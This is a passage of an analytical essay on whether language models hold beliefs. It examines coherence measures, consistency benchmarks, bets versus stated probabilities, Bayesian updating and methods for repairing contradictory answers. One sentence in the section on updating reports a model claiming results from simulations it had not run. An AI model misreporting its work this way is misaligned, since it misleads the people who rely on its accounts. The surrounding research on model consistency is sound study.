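If human raters reward a model for truthful answers during further training, its states acquire a new purpose and can become beliefs. Giving the model cameras, or training it on text selected for being true, might have the same effect. Hofweber and colleagues admit that raters can only reward what they think is true, but people's senses don't give them direct access to the truth either. The visual models of 2019 are a borderline case by this standard, because they learned to match people's answers about photographs, and those people were presumably trying to be right.

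A system that aims at truth has a reason to keep its beliefs coherent. Hofweber and colleagues measure how strongly a model believes a claim by asking whether it is true and dividing the probability of "yes", in any wording, by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4, "no" 0.1, and evasive replies the rest, its degree of belief is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. The Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccuracy, adds up the squared distances between degrees of belief and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. A model that believes both a claim and its negation to degree 0.8 gets a penalty of 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, whichever of them is true. Lowering both to 0.5 would reduce the penalty to 0.5. The model could therefore calculate that the change would make its beliefs more accurate, without knowing anything about the subject.

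An incoherent model may still have beliefs, because coherence is a norm of rationality that believers can break. Davidson and David Lewis, however, did make coherence a condition for having beliefs, on the grounds that isolated "beliefs" that fit with nothing else would not be beliefs. The two positions are compatible if having beliefs requires some minimum of coherence and rationality requires much more, in which case the dispute is about where that minimum lies.

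Contradictions are also hard to interpret in models that have gone through both kinds of training. A contradictory answer might show that the model failed to be coherent, or that it successfully learned from contradictory text. Hofweber and colleagues propose distinguishing these explanations by training models from scratch on text with a known amount of contradiction. They report that in related experiments, the models' probabilities tracked the degree of incoherence in the text.

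### Coherent probabilities that produce inconsistent answers

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that some inconsistency is unavoidable in a system that chooses its words by their probability. Suppose a model assigns a 40% probability to a photograph showing exactly one bird, 40% to exactly two and 20% to none. These probabilities are coherent. But if the model always gives the more probable answer, it will say "no" when asked whether there is exactly one bird, "no" when asked whether there are exactly two, and "yes" when asked whether there are any, although it assigns no probability to any other number. If it chooses answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, it will sometimes contradict itself when asked the same question again.

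Goldstein's argument accounts for some contradictions but not those in the bird example, where the model answered "yes" when asked about two birds and "no" when asked about any birds. Under the same rule of picking the more probable answer, two birds would have to be more than 50% likely and any birds less than 50% likely. Coherent probabilities can't have this pattern, because whenever there are two birds, there are some birds. Either the model's probabilities were incoherent or the readout did not pick the more probable answer.

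The same problem affects numerical forecasts. In one of Goldstein's examples, A and B can't both happen, and a model is unsure which of three forecasts is right:

| Forecast | Model's confidence in it | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The model's most likely answer is 30% for A alone and 40% for B alone. For "A or B", two of the forecasts agree on 30%, so the model gives that answer with a probability of 0.6. These answers make "A or B" less likely than B. A person unsure which forecast was right would average them and say 21%, 25% and 46%, where the first two add up to the third. Betting at the model's prices would also lose money. If someone bought bets paying $100 on A and on B and sold one on "A or B", they would pay $70 and receive $30. Any winnings would cancel out, so they would lose $40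 whatever happened.

Goldstein thinks inconsistent answers count against models having beliefs, not only against their being ideally rational. People are incoherent too, but psychologists can explain their lapses as noise or specific biases that disturb a general tendency to pursue goals sensibly. On Goldstein's view, a model's answers follow its word probabilities, so citing beliefs and desires adds nothing to the explanation.

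This argument is less convincing than the mathematics. What the model takes to be true may best explain its word probabilities, just as beliefs can explain a person's behavior even though nerve cells produce all of it. Some philosophers also think that people assert whatever they find most likely. If so, people should produce the same "no", "no", "yes" pattern. The argument also assumes that the model answers each question in a fresh conversation. Goldstein accepts that a model that can see its earlier answers could keep the later ones consistent with them.

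### The belief measurements of 2021

Hase and colleagues tried to measure how closely real models' answers resembled beliefs. They used models with roughly 100 million parameters, tiny by later standards, and trained one kind to judge statements true or false. The test paired facts with claims they imply, such as "A viper is a vertebrate" with "A viper has a brain". When the models judged a fact true, they also judged the implied claim correctly 85.6% of the time.

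Any rule of the form "if A, then B" implies its contrapositive, "if not B, then not A". Given the rule that vertebrates have brains, a model that answers that a viper has no brain must also answer that it is not a vertebrate to be consistent. The models' answers followed the contrapositive in only 16.5% of the cases where it applied.

This looks like an inability to reason backward, but a rule and its contrapositive are logically equivalent, and exactly the same pairs of answers break both. The models also judged 93.7% of the facts true. Combining that figure with the two consistency scores gives approximately these counts for every 10,000 pairs:

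| | Implied claim judged correctly | Implied claim judged wrongly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact judged true | 8,020 | 1,346 | 9,366 |
| Fact judged false | 368 | 266 | 634 |

The contradictions are the 1,346 pairs in which a model accepted the fact but got the claim wrong. They make up 14.4% of the cases where the rule applies and 83.5% of the cases where the contrapositive applies. The whole gap between the scores arises because the contrapositive applies in far fewer cases.

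Hase and colleagues suggest that the models were too ready to answer "true". That bias would produce a gap like this one, but so would ordinary accuracy, because every fact in the test was true and a good model should rarely call one false. The models judged only 634 facts false and 1,612 claims wrongly, so the contrapositive score could not have exceeded 39%. If the two answers had been unrelated, it would have been about 6%. The actual score of 16.5% indicates a weak connection (a kappa of about 0.16), and some of that connection may come from pairs on subjects the models knew little about. The score of 85.6% is also weak evidence of a connection, since the models judged 83.7% of all the claims correctly.

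Hase and colleagues also tested whether models that answered open questions gave the same answer when the wording changed. In one dataset, for instance, models were asked which team Ali Kanaan plays for and which team he is associated with. The answers matched for 69.5% of such pairs, although only 21.0% of the models' answers on this dataset were right. Two unrelated wrong answers to an open question seldom match, so many of the mistakes must have come from something that stayed the same when the wording changed. On a second dataset, the answers matched for only 25.8% of pairs. Its rewordings also changed people's names, and some questions had several right answers (a chemist may have won more than one award), so two different answers were not always inconsistent.

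Hase and colleagues concluded that the models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent. The paraphrase results suggest that this extent varied a good deal with the kind of question.

### How much of the variation comes from meaning

Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, make consistency part of the definition of a world model. Under their strict definition, a model has a world model if it gives the same answers, with the same probabilities, to any two prompts that ask for the same thing, and different answers to prompts that ask for different things. A model that writes "three" after one wording and "3" after another would fail this test. They therefore define a sufficient world model, which requires only that the values of the answers match. An evaluator assigns those values and decides which prompts mean the same thing.

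To measure how close a model comes, they divide the variation in its answers into three shares:

variation from meaning + variation from wording + remaining variation = 1

For example, a tester asks a model how many trucks are needed for a small move and a large one, using two wordings for each. The average answers are 2 and 4 trucks for the small move and 8 and 10 for the large one. The two moves average 3 and 9, so the variance from meaning is 9. Each wording's average is 1 away from the average for its move, so the variance from wording is 1. If repeating the same prompt produces a variance of 10, meaning accounts for 45% of the total variance, wording for 5% and repetition for 50%. Excluding the variance from repetition, meaning accounts for 90%.

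Kunievsky and Evans tested five models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 15 everyday tasks. For each task they collected 7,500 answers, using three versions of the request, 50 wordings of each version and 50 repetitions of each wording. They produced the wordings by having another model translate each prompt through two other languages and back into English. For every model, differences between repeated answers to the same prompt made up the largest share of the variation, partly because the tasks left room for different assumptions. The largest model generally responded most to changes in meaning, but often by a modest margin, and it was also slightly more sensitive to wording.

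The definition needs both conditions because a model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly stable but represents nothing. In one test, an 8-billion-parameter model was asked how many trucks to rent for 150, 500 or 1,000 boxes. Wording accounted for only about 0.4% of the variation in its answers, but the number of boxes also had almost no effect. The shares of variation attributed to wording and meaning also depend on the tester's choices, because comparing 150 boxes with 1,000 will produce more variation from meaning than comparing 150 with 160.

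The definition is also too lenient about the contradictions in the bird example. "How many birds?" and "Is there 1 bird?" are different questions, so the definition doesn't require their answers to be consistent. A model that answered "1" to every wording of the first question and "no" to every wording of the second would pass. Kunievsky and Evans measure whether a model recognizes the same question in different words, which is necessary but not sufficient for a coherent picture of the world.

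### Between a perfect logician and a table of answers

If having beliefs required full consistency, people would have none. Many people contradict themselves even on ordinary subjects such as whales. People also can't see everything that follows from their beliefs. Someone who learns the rules of arithmetic doesn't immediately believe every theorem. Even checking beliefs for consistency soon becomes unmanageable, because a hundred yes/no claims can be true or false in 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and no known method can always find a consistent one efficiently.

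Some inconsistency is reasonable. A careful author may believe each of the 300 claims in a book and also believe that the book contains a mistake, although these beliefs can't all be true. If each claim is 99% likely to be right and the errors are independent, the chance that all 300 are right is about 5%. Giving up any one of the 300 beliefs would make the author more consistent but probably less accurate.

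A standard for having beliefs that considers only whether answers agree is also too lenient. Someone could make a table of a thousand questions about the bird photograph, with a true answer beside each one. The table's consistency would be 1, but it would not have beliefs, just as a book doesn't.

Representationalists can deny that a lookup table has beliefs because its entries are independent of each other. In a table with 1,000 entries, changing the answer to "Is there 1 bird?" leaves the other 999 as they were, whereas a person who learns that there are two birds will change many answers at once. Interpretationists have more difficulty ruling out the table, since a large enough one would behave exactly like a believer. They can reply that no such table could exist, because even a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ strings of ten words. Any real system that can answer new questions must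 therefore do more than look up answers.

Goldstein and Levinstein use performance on new cases to argue that networks don't merely memorize. Othello has four possible opening moves, and researchers trained a network only on games that began with three of them. It played games that began with the fourth just as well. Another network, trained to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, first memorized its examples and failed on new ones. With more training, it developed a general method and then discarded what it had memorized.

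A workable minimum standard for having beliefs therefore lies between the logician's full consistency and a lookup table's unconnected answers. Some of a system's answers should make it possible to predict others, including answers to new questions, better than its general accuracy would. When the system changes its answer about whether a claim is true, it should also change some of its answers about what follows from that claim. People meet this standard on most subjects despite their contradictions. The true-or-false models of 2021 barely met the prediction requirement, and the bird answers don't meet it at all.

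A model that falls below this minimum may still have a world model, even if it has no beliefs. A representation that guides behavior too erratically to be a belief is still a representation, and Hofweber and colleagues allow that a system with no beliefs of any kind could have an accurate world model. On an interpretationist or dispositional account, contradictory answers can therefore rule out a belief about the number of birds, but to show that the network has no internal record of the birds, researchers would have to look for one and fail to find it.

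## Whether inconsistency fades as models become more capable

The 2021 models that answered true-or-false questions barely met a minimum standard for having beliefs, but they were tiny compared with current models. If contradictions vanish in more capable models, they were a defect of weak models, but any kinds that persist need another explanation.

Some of the improvement in consistency follows automatically from greater accuracy, because more accurate answers agree more often even if nothing inside the model connects them. The effect is larger when a test requires a whole set of right answers. On five independent questions, a model with 90% accuracy gets all five right 59% of the time, and a model with 98% accuracy does so 90% of the time. It is more informative to test whether a model's answers to some questions predict its answers to others, regardless of whether those answers are right.

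### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran a test of this kind on nine models, with 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical cases, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the Werewolf cases, it read a transcript of a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the social science cases, it read a description of an experiment and judged whether the average result would be higher under condition A or condition B.

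Each case has one unknown fact, and the model answered 16 prompts about it:

| Kind of prompt | Number | Example for a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Probability as a number | 1 | "0.15" |
| Probability in one of five categories | 2 | "somewhat unlikely" |
| Plain decision | 1 | screen for the disease or not |
| Decision with a stated threshold | 4 | screen if the probability is at least 20% |
| Bet | 4 | gain 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |
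| Decision with stated costs | 4 | missing a case costs 4 times as much as a needless screening |

The last three examples call for the same decision. A bet that gains r points or loses 1 is worth taking when the probability of winning is at least 1/(r + 1), which is 20% for r = 4. Smolin and Wilder used four values of r, with thresholds from 5% to 33.3%, and phrased each decision in all three ways.

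They then assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all the answers to a case. For each yes/no decision j, their model is:

logit P(yes to j) = α_j + β_j × logit(z), with β_j > 0

The function logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x ÷ (1 − x), which converts a probability into a number that can take any value. The parameter α_j describes how readily the language model answers "yes" to prompt j, and β_j describes how strongly its answer depends on z. Both are the same for every case in a domain, so only z can distinguish one patient from another. The probability that the model gives as a number varies but averages z, which puts z on the ordinary probability scale.

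Suppose β is 2 and α is 2.77 for the 4-to-1 bet. The model then accepts the bet 16% of the time when z is 0.1, half the time when z is 0.2, and 94% of the time when z is 0.5. A larger β would make the change around 0.2 more abrupt.

Because β_j must be positive, a higher z can never make "yes" less likely. This requirement follows a condition from *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), which examines what choices must look like if an agent acts roughly in its own interest, given its beliefs. Without a restriction of this kind, a single number could encode any behavior, and there would be no reason to interpret z as a degree of belief.

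Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from some cases and tested the predictions on others. For each new case, they inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, which extends the AUC to answers with more than two values. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variance in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower, and scores broadly rose with general capability. The strongest models switched from "no" to "yes" fairly sharply as z rose, while the weaker ones switched gradually and erratically.

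For the strongest models, the predictions also carried over to unfamiliar prompts. Their AUC was still close to 1 when Smolin and Wilder left out both one way of framing decisions, such as bets, and a whole domain. For weaker models, the predictions became much worse without examples of the same framing or domain.

If a model is fragmented, with one estimate behind its stated probabilities and another behind its bets, predicting its answers should require two numbers per case. Smolin and Wilder tried using two, but the predictions hardly improved for any model in any domain. The weaker models' answers therefore seem to have been noisy rather than the product of two separate, orderly estimates.

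However, a model can score highly with a very poor picture of the patient. If it looked only at age, one number would still predict its 16 answers well. Every prompt also repeated the full case description, so a model could work out its estimate afresh each time without keeping it between prompts. An interpretationist could still call this a belief, since it explains what the model does. But all 16 prompts concern the same fact. This is like asking for probabilities, bets and verdicts on whether the bird photograph shows exactly one bird, without ever asking whether it shows any.

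### Conflicting answers on different scales

For the best models, most of the 16 answers added little predictive performance. A single stated probability gave over 90% of the performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers, measured as the rise in concordance above 0.5, the level expected from guessing. For example, if the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the share would be 0.37 ÷ 0.40, or about 93%. In weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer guide to their other answers.

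A model's stated probabilities can predict its decisions even when the two conflict. Suppose a model puts the chance that a patient has kidney disease at 60% but declines a bet that gains 2 points if the patient has it and loses 1 if not. The bet is worth taking at any probability above one third, so the two answers seem inconsistent. But the model may accept such bets only when its stated probability is above 70%. Someone who knew this threshold could then predict the model's bets from its stated probabilities.

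Smolin and Wilder looked for this pattern by calculating the value of z at which each model was equally likely to say "yes" or "no". In GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they plotted, these values were close to the thresholds in the instructions, however they framed the decision. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B, the values were further from the thresholds and depended on the framing. Weaker models often required a higher probability before accepting a bet. Smolin and Wilder conclude that weaker models' conflicting answers can sometimes reflect one hidden quantity reported on different scales, and that these models may have degrees of belief without holding them as probabilities.

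This is a threshold offset that varies with the kind of decision, so it supports the view that some contradictions are faults of reporting, and it shows that such faults shrink in stronger models. However, Smolin and Wilder note that a reluctance to bet could also be ordinary caution about risk. A difference of scale also explains only answers that rise and fall together, and much of weak models' behavior is too erratic to fit that pattern.

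### Stacked negations and quantifiers

A model can treat one uncertain fact consistently and still mishandle a question's logical form. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four rewordings. One base question is whether cats are mammals, and one of its rewordings is "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" The two negations cancel, so the expected answer is still "yes".

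GPT-5.4-mini and the more capable GPT-5.4 both answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly, but GPT-5.4-mini was consistent on 60.3% of question families, compared with 86.6% for GPT-5.4. However, Gu and Chen count a family as consistent only if all five answers are right, so their measure also reflects accuracy on the rewordings, which are harder.

The remaining failures were concentrated in a few categories. The table gives the percentage of consistent families for GPT-5.4 in each category, without reasoning and with reasoning set to high. Each category has 50 families.

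| Category | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nested negation | 50 | 94 |
| Conditional fallacies | 84 | 98 |
| Propositional logic | 86 | 100 |
| Quantifiers ("all", "some", "no") | 92 | 20 |
| Syllogisms | 94 | 94 |
| De Morgan's laws | 100 | 100 |
| Several steps of inference | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.4 failed 47 families both with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, 25 of the failures involved nested negation. With reasoning, 40 involved quantifiers, because the model answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions and was wrong each time.

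If GPT-5.4 had given that answer to all five versions of a question, it would have been wrong but consistent, and Gu and Chen would still have counted the family as inconsistent. Their breakdown shows this was rare. Of the 119 answers, 38 were to double negations, 26 to rewritten quantifiers, 26 to questions with the opposite meaning and 24 to base questions, leaving five for the remaining rewording. So at most five of the 40 families can have received that answer throughout, and at least 35 were inconsistent in the ordinary sense.

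The results on nested negations are harder to interpret because, in everyday English, "Is it not the case that...?" invites agreement with whatever follows. Someone could answer "no" to the question about cats while believing that cats are mammals. Gu and Chen checked the questions themselves but did not test whether other people read them as intended. Some of the 50% failure rate may therefore come from the wording rather than the logic, although GPT-5.4 usually found the intended reading when it reasoned first.

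General capability is also not the best predictor of consistency here. OpenAI's o4-mini, a smaller model trained specifically for reasoning, was consistent on 96.9% of families, more than any other model in the test. Telling GPT-5.4 to think step by step made no difference to its consistency.

### Bets and probabilities that do not fit together

Smolin and Wilder found that strong models bet much as their stated probabilities predict. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, had found that seven older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, often did not. Each model gave probabilities for questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether an AI company would reach a certain revenue. It then saw the market's probability and placed a bet. A model that gives an event a 70% probability should bet on it if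 the market's probability is 50%. At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side its own probability favored, and the GPT models bet on the other side more than half the time.

The direction of the bets stayed largely the same when Pal and colleagues changed the goal that the models were supposed to maximize, with correlations of around 85% to 90%, so the bets were not random. The fragmentation view predicts this pattern, in which each kind of answer is stable but the kinds disagree with each other.

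The market's probability complicates this because it is also evidence about the event. Pal and colleagues told the models that the market was fair, but also that they should bet according to their own beliefs. A model that moved its estimate partway from 70% toward the market's 50% would still bet on the event. If it fully adopted the market's estimate, it would have no reason to prefer either side, and its bets would match its original belief about half the time. Trust in the market could therefore explain a match rate near 50%, but not one well below it.

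The bets in Smolin and Wilder's test had fixed payoffs and no market price, and most of their models were newer than Pal and colleagues'. Either difference could explain why the results disagree. In Pal and colleagues' test, a model's accuracy was a weak guide to whether its bets fitted its beliefs, with rank correlations from 0.11 to 0.64 across only seven models.

Models can also give inconsistent probabilities for related events. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models how likely a stock's next-day return was to fall within various ranges, with each question in a separate session. In one set of answers, the probabilities were 40.00% for one range, 38.33% for the next and 81.67% for the two combined, although the first two add up to 78.33%. Someone who bought bets on the separate ranges and sold one on the combined range would profit whatever the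 stock did. Spread over three equal stakes, the profit is (0.8167 − 0.7833) ÷ 3, or about 0.011 per unit staked. Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest profit of this kind.

The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91). Random error in the answers could produce both results. Errors with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points would make the probabilities badly incoherent but add only about 0.02 to a Brier score, roughly the whole range between the models.

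Even GPT-OSS-120B was less coherent when the questions had more logical connections, for instance when they linked the returns of two stocks. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could increase its incoherence tenfold. A low incoherence score on a simple set of questions therefore does not guarantee a low score on a set with more logical connections.

### Revising an answer under new evidence

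A model whose current answers are consistent may still revise them inconsistently when it learns something new. The standard for revision is Bayes' theorem, which calculates the new probability of a hypothesis from its old probability and from how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false.

Pal and colleagues tested this by having models predict diabetes from patient records. They gave a model some of a patient's measurements, took its probability of diabetes from its scores for the two possible answers, then gave it the rest and took the probability again. The second probability typically differed by 24 to 50 percentage points from the one they calculated by applying Bayes' theorem to the model's own estimates. For most of the models, the extra measurements made the predictions worse. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that some of the inconsistencies they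 found may come from poor methods of extracting a model's confidence.

More capable models seem to be more consistent, but the evidence is mixed. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pretrained models followed the theorem more closely when updating their beliefs. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates followed the theorem less and less closely over the course of repeated games.

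Training that rewards good results could also preserve this kind of inconsistency as models become more capable. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others followed a learned rule of thumb and often led to better results on the task. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' underlying probabilities were wrong, since exact updating carries such errors forward while a rule of thumb may partly compensate for them.

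Reasoning makes models much more accurate when the problem supplies the right probabilities. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented classes of proteins, told the models exactly how likely each class was to produce each experimental result, and asked for updated probabilities after each experiment. The models' answers were far from correct without reasoning, but recent models were almost exactly right when they reasoned. In a harder version that required a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from simulations it had not run, but it came close to the right answer once it could execute code.

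The most direct evidence that scale alone is not enough comes from coin tosses. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, distinguish what a belief predicts from how much evidence it is worth, which they call its weight. An observer who starts out with no view about a coin and sees k heads in n tosses should predict heads on the next toss with probability

p = (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

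One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give a predicted probability of heads of 0.5, but the next toss should change the first prediction much more than the second. For an ideal observer, the weight of a belief is n, the number of tosses observed.

Li and colleagues gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, either a toss-by-toss record of 64 coin tosses or a summary of how many were heads and tails, which contains the same evidence about the coin. They then added 16 new tosses and measured how far the models' estimates moved. In six of the models, they also compared records and summaries that had led to nearly identical estimates. In four of these six, the new tosses moved the estimate 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In another, they moved it 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary. Only one model's estimate moved by a similar amount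 after both.

Across all nine models and two ways of asking, the 64 tosses counted as much as 20 to 53 tosses should when presented as a record, and as much as 9 to 151 when presented as a summary. If half of the original 64 tosses were heads and 12 of the 16 new ones are, the estimate should rise from 0.50 to 0.55. With a weight of 9 it would rise to 0.65, and with a weight of 151 only to 0.52.

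The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. One with 397 billion parameters gave the summary a weight of 9 when asked how many heads to expect in 100 tosses, and 25 when asked about the next toss. Li and colleagues propose that the models estimate the amount of evidence from the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a count of it. If so, the form of the evidence and the wording of the question would both affect the result.

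These figures are for answers without reasoning. When three of the models reasoned first, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, giving both the summary and the record a weight of 58 to 67. If they miscounted, they answered from the wrong total. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record. The problem had therefore nearly disappeared from some of the most capable models but not all, and their replies do not show whether hidden reasoning was responsible.

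### What capability and reasoning each improve

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the tests measure different things. Smolin and Wilder tested whether models treat one uncertain fact consistently under many framings. Gu and Chen tested how models handle the logical form of questions, and Li and colleagues tested how models revise their estimates. A model could have a consistent estimate of the chance of kidney disease, but lose track of two negations in a question about it and then give a new test result too much weight.

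Written reasoning also explains some of the differences. Smolin and Wilder's prompts all told the model to reason before answering, and in the other tests reasoning removed most of the failures on nested negation and evidence weight. Smolin and Wilder's strongest results may therefore partly reflect the benefit of writing out intermediate steps. Capability still matters, since the weaker models were given the same instruction and were much less consistent. Reasoning can also introduce new inconsistencies, as GPT-5.4's answers about quantifiers show. The computer-checked proofs that AI systems found in 2026 do not show how consistent a model's unaided answers are, because the checker rejects any invalid step.

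The contradictions that persist occur mostly when a model answers directly and has to keep track of an intermediate result, such as a count or the effect of a negation, without writing it down. Once the result is in the text, every later step can use it. This pattern fits the view that a model has no single internal record that all its answers draw on, but it would also appear if the model had such a record and used it unreliably.

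### Contradictions between separate runs

Reasoning creates a further difficulty because language models usually generate text partly at random, so two runs on the same case can reason differently and reach different answers. Smolin and Wilder measured this in Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had the model write five separate pieces of reasoning, without requiring it to commit to a number, and then sampled five probabilities after each piece.

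Differences between the pieces of reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variance in the probabilities for a case. If the probabilities for one patient had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, those differences alone would account for a standard deviation of about 7.

In a second experiment, they collected answers to all 16 prompts after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning usually helped to predict answers that followed another, but answers that followed the same piece were generally better predictors, sometimes much better. What looks like a belief therefore comes partly from the model and partly from the particular run.

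Whether two answers contradict each other depends on what holds the beliefs. If each conversation creates a separate agent, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest, two runs that estimate a patient's chance of disease at 30% and 50% are like two doctors who disagree. If the model is the believer, the two answers are inconsistent. Philosophers have also suggested that the believer might be something in between, such as a persona the model adopts.

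Filbry and colleagues found that models contradict themselves much less when related questions are asked in a single conversation. They asked three models for probabilities of related future events, such as a film receiving at least a certain rating. A film can't be more likely to reach a higher rating than a lower one. When the questions were asked in separate conversations, in nearly every comparison more than half of the sets of answers broke a rule of probability. Within a single conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only one of 30 sets. Filbry and colleagues think that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting representation shared across separate conversations.

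Both figures need careful interpretation. Answers of 62% and 63% to two versions of one question break a rule just as answers of 20% and 90% do, so the high rate does not show that the conflicts were large. Within a conversation, a model that has given 70% for an event can get 30% for its opposite by subtraction, without drawing on any view of the event itself. *From Drift to Coherence* also reports that when a model answers the same question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view, its probabilities drift at first, although those answers contain no new evidence.

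Two conflicting answers from separate runs can't both be right, and a user who relies on the wrong one may be harmed. But they are evidence of conflicting pictures of the world only if the conflict is systematic. Both runs use the same network and the same facts about the patient, so a difference may be due to chance. A tester can check by asking each question many times. If the model's stated probabilities and its bets both center on 40%, occasional conflicts are noise around one estimate. If one centers on 40% and the other on 60%, the conflict is systematic and will persist with more repetitions.

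Chance cannot explain all the contradictions. The 2019 visual models always chose the highest-scoring answer from a fixed list, so asking about the birds again would have produced the same contradictions. Gu and Chen set GPT-5.4 to always choose the most probable next word, so chance probably had little to do with its failures on nested negation.

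## What repairing inconsistent answers shows about the cause

Researchers have tried many ways to remove contradictions from models' answers. Each attempt also tests the three explanations, which predict different results. If a model has the right answer but reports it badly, a small, general correction should work even on kinds of questions that weren't used to make it. If the model has learned only surface correlations, training on implied questions should teach it more correlations, improving its answers on the trained forms but hardly at all on others. If it keeps separate records, those records will continue to contradict each other until something connects them.

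What a successful repair shows about the cause also depends on how much information the repair adds. In the experiment by Villuri and colleagues, a correction consisting of a single number took a small model from 50% to 81% on logic problems. One number can't contain the answers to 1,200 questions, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. Other repairs add thousands of training questions, a list of rules or a second neural network, so when one of them works, the knowledge may have come from the repair.

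### Retraining on implied questions

Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the seven models from their 2019 evaluation. For each training question that had generated implications, they added one of these to the training data. They then tested the models on new generated implications and on the ones that people had written. All figures are percentages, before and after retraining:

| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Consistency, generated | Consistency, human-written |
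|---|---|---|---|
| Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer | 61.5 → 60.8 | 72.7 → 94.4 | 73.0 → 75.6 |
| Counting model | 65.2 → 64.8 | 75.0 → 94.1 | 73.8 → 77.3 |
| Bilinear attention network | 64.5 → 64.6 | 72.4 → 95.0 | 72.3 → 77.9 |
| Four reading models | 77.9–81.5 → 76.4–81.3 | 70.9–72.9 → 79.1–81.5 | 66.5–70.7 → 68.1–73.9 |

Before retraining, the visual models failed about equally often on both sets. Retraining removed about four-fifths of their failures on the generated questions, but only a tenth to a fifth on the human ones. All the human questions about images had yes/no answers too, so if the fault had been a general one in how the models turned a correct understanding of an image into "yes" or "no", correcting it should have helped on both sets.

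Even the small gain on human-written questions may not be real transfer. The workers sometimes wrote implications much like the software's. If accuracy rose as much on those as on the generated ones, and not at all on the rest, an overlap of 12% to 25% would account for the whole gain. Ribeiro and colleagues don't give the actual overlap. They warn that the added questions may introduce biases of their own. One possible source is the generated "Are there any...?" questions, which nearly always have the answer "yes", so a retrained model could get them right without using the picture.

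The sceptical view predicts this result, but the result doesn't rule out a coherent picture of the scene. One worker inferred from "double decker" that the buses have two levels. A model could represent the buses accurately and still fail that question because it had never learned what "double decker" means. The fixed-list model's training also evidently taught it a little more than the templates, since its consistency rose from 59.3% to 64.7% on GQA, a different set of machine-written questions.

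The method of training may affect how far the improvement spreads. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave language models a list of who stands in front of whom, then reversed the wording of some entries, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" became "Bob is behind Amy". Training a model to imitate correct answers carried over very little to cases outside the training data. Rewarding it for correct answers carried over better, but many failures remained. When the researchers replaced the direction words with invented ones, the models' answers to the two versions agreed hardly more often than chance, even though the researchers had explained that one word was the converse of the other.

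### Penalizing contradictions during training

Adding implied questions to the training data rewards a model for each right answer separately. Tascon-Morales, Márquez-Neila and Sznitman (2023), in *Logical Implications for Visual Question Answering Consistency*, instead penalized a visual model for pairs of answers that conflict. Suppose that one answer implies another, and that the model gives them probabilities π₁ and π₂. The penalty is:

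penalty = −(1 − π₂) ln(1 − π₁) − π₁ ln π₂

If a model is 90% sure that the couch is blue but only 20% sure that anything in the picture is blue, the penalty is 3.29. Raising the second probability to 90% cuts it to 0.33, and lowering the first to 10% cuts it to 0.25. The penalty therefore pushes the two answers toward agreement without favoring the true one. Ordinary training on correct answers, which continues alongside the penalty, pushes the model toward the true answer.

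The gains were small for LXMERT, a stronger model than those of 2019. Its consistency rose from 76.2% to 78.8% and its accuracy from 75.1% to 75.2%. The consistency measure also gives credit for implications that don't apply. In another count, the training removed 4,553 of 5,771 inconsistencies and introduced 1,562 new ones. That would be a net cut of about half, which is hard to reconcile with the cut of about a tenth implied by the consistency scores. Consistency rose more in a separate model for questions about retinal scans, from 90.0% to 95.8%. That model's dataset included the logical relations between questions, whereas for LXMERT a language model had to infer them and was right about 79% of the time.

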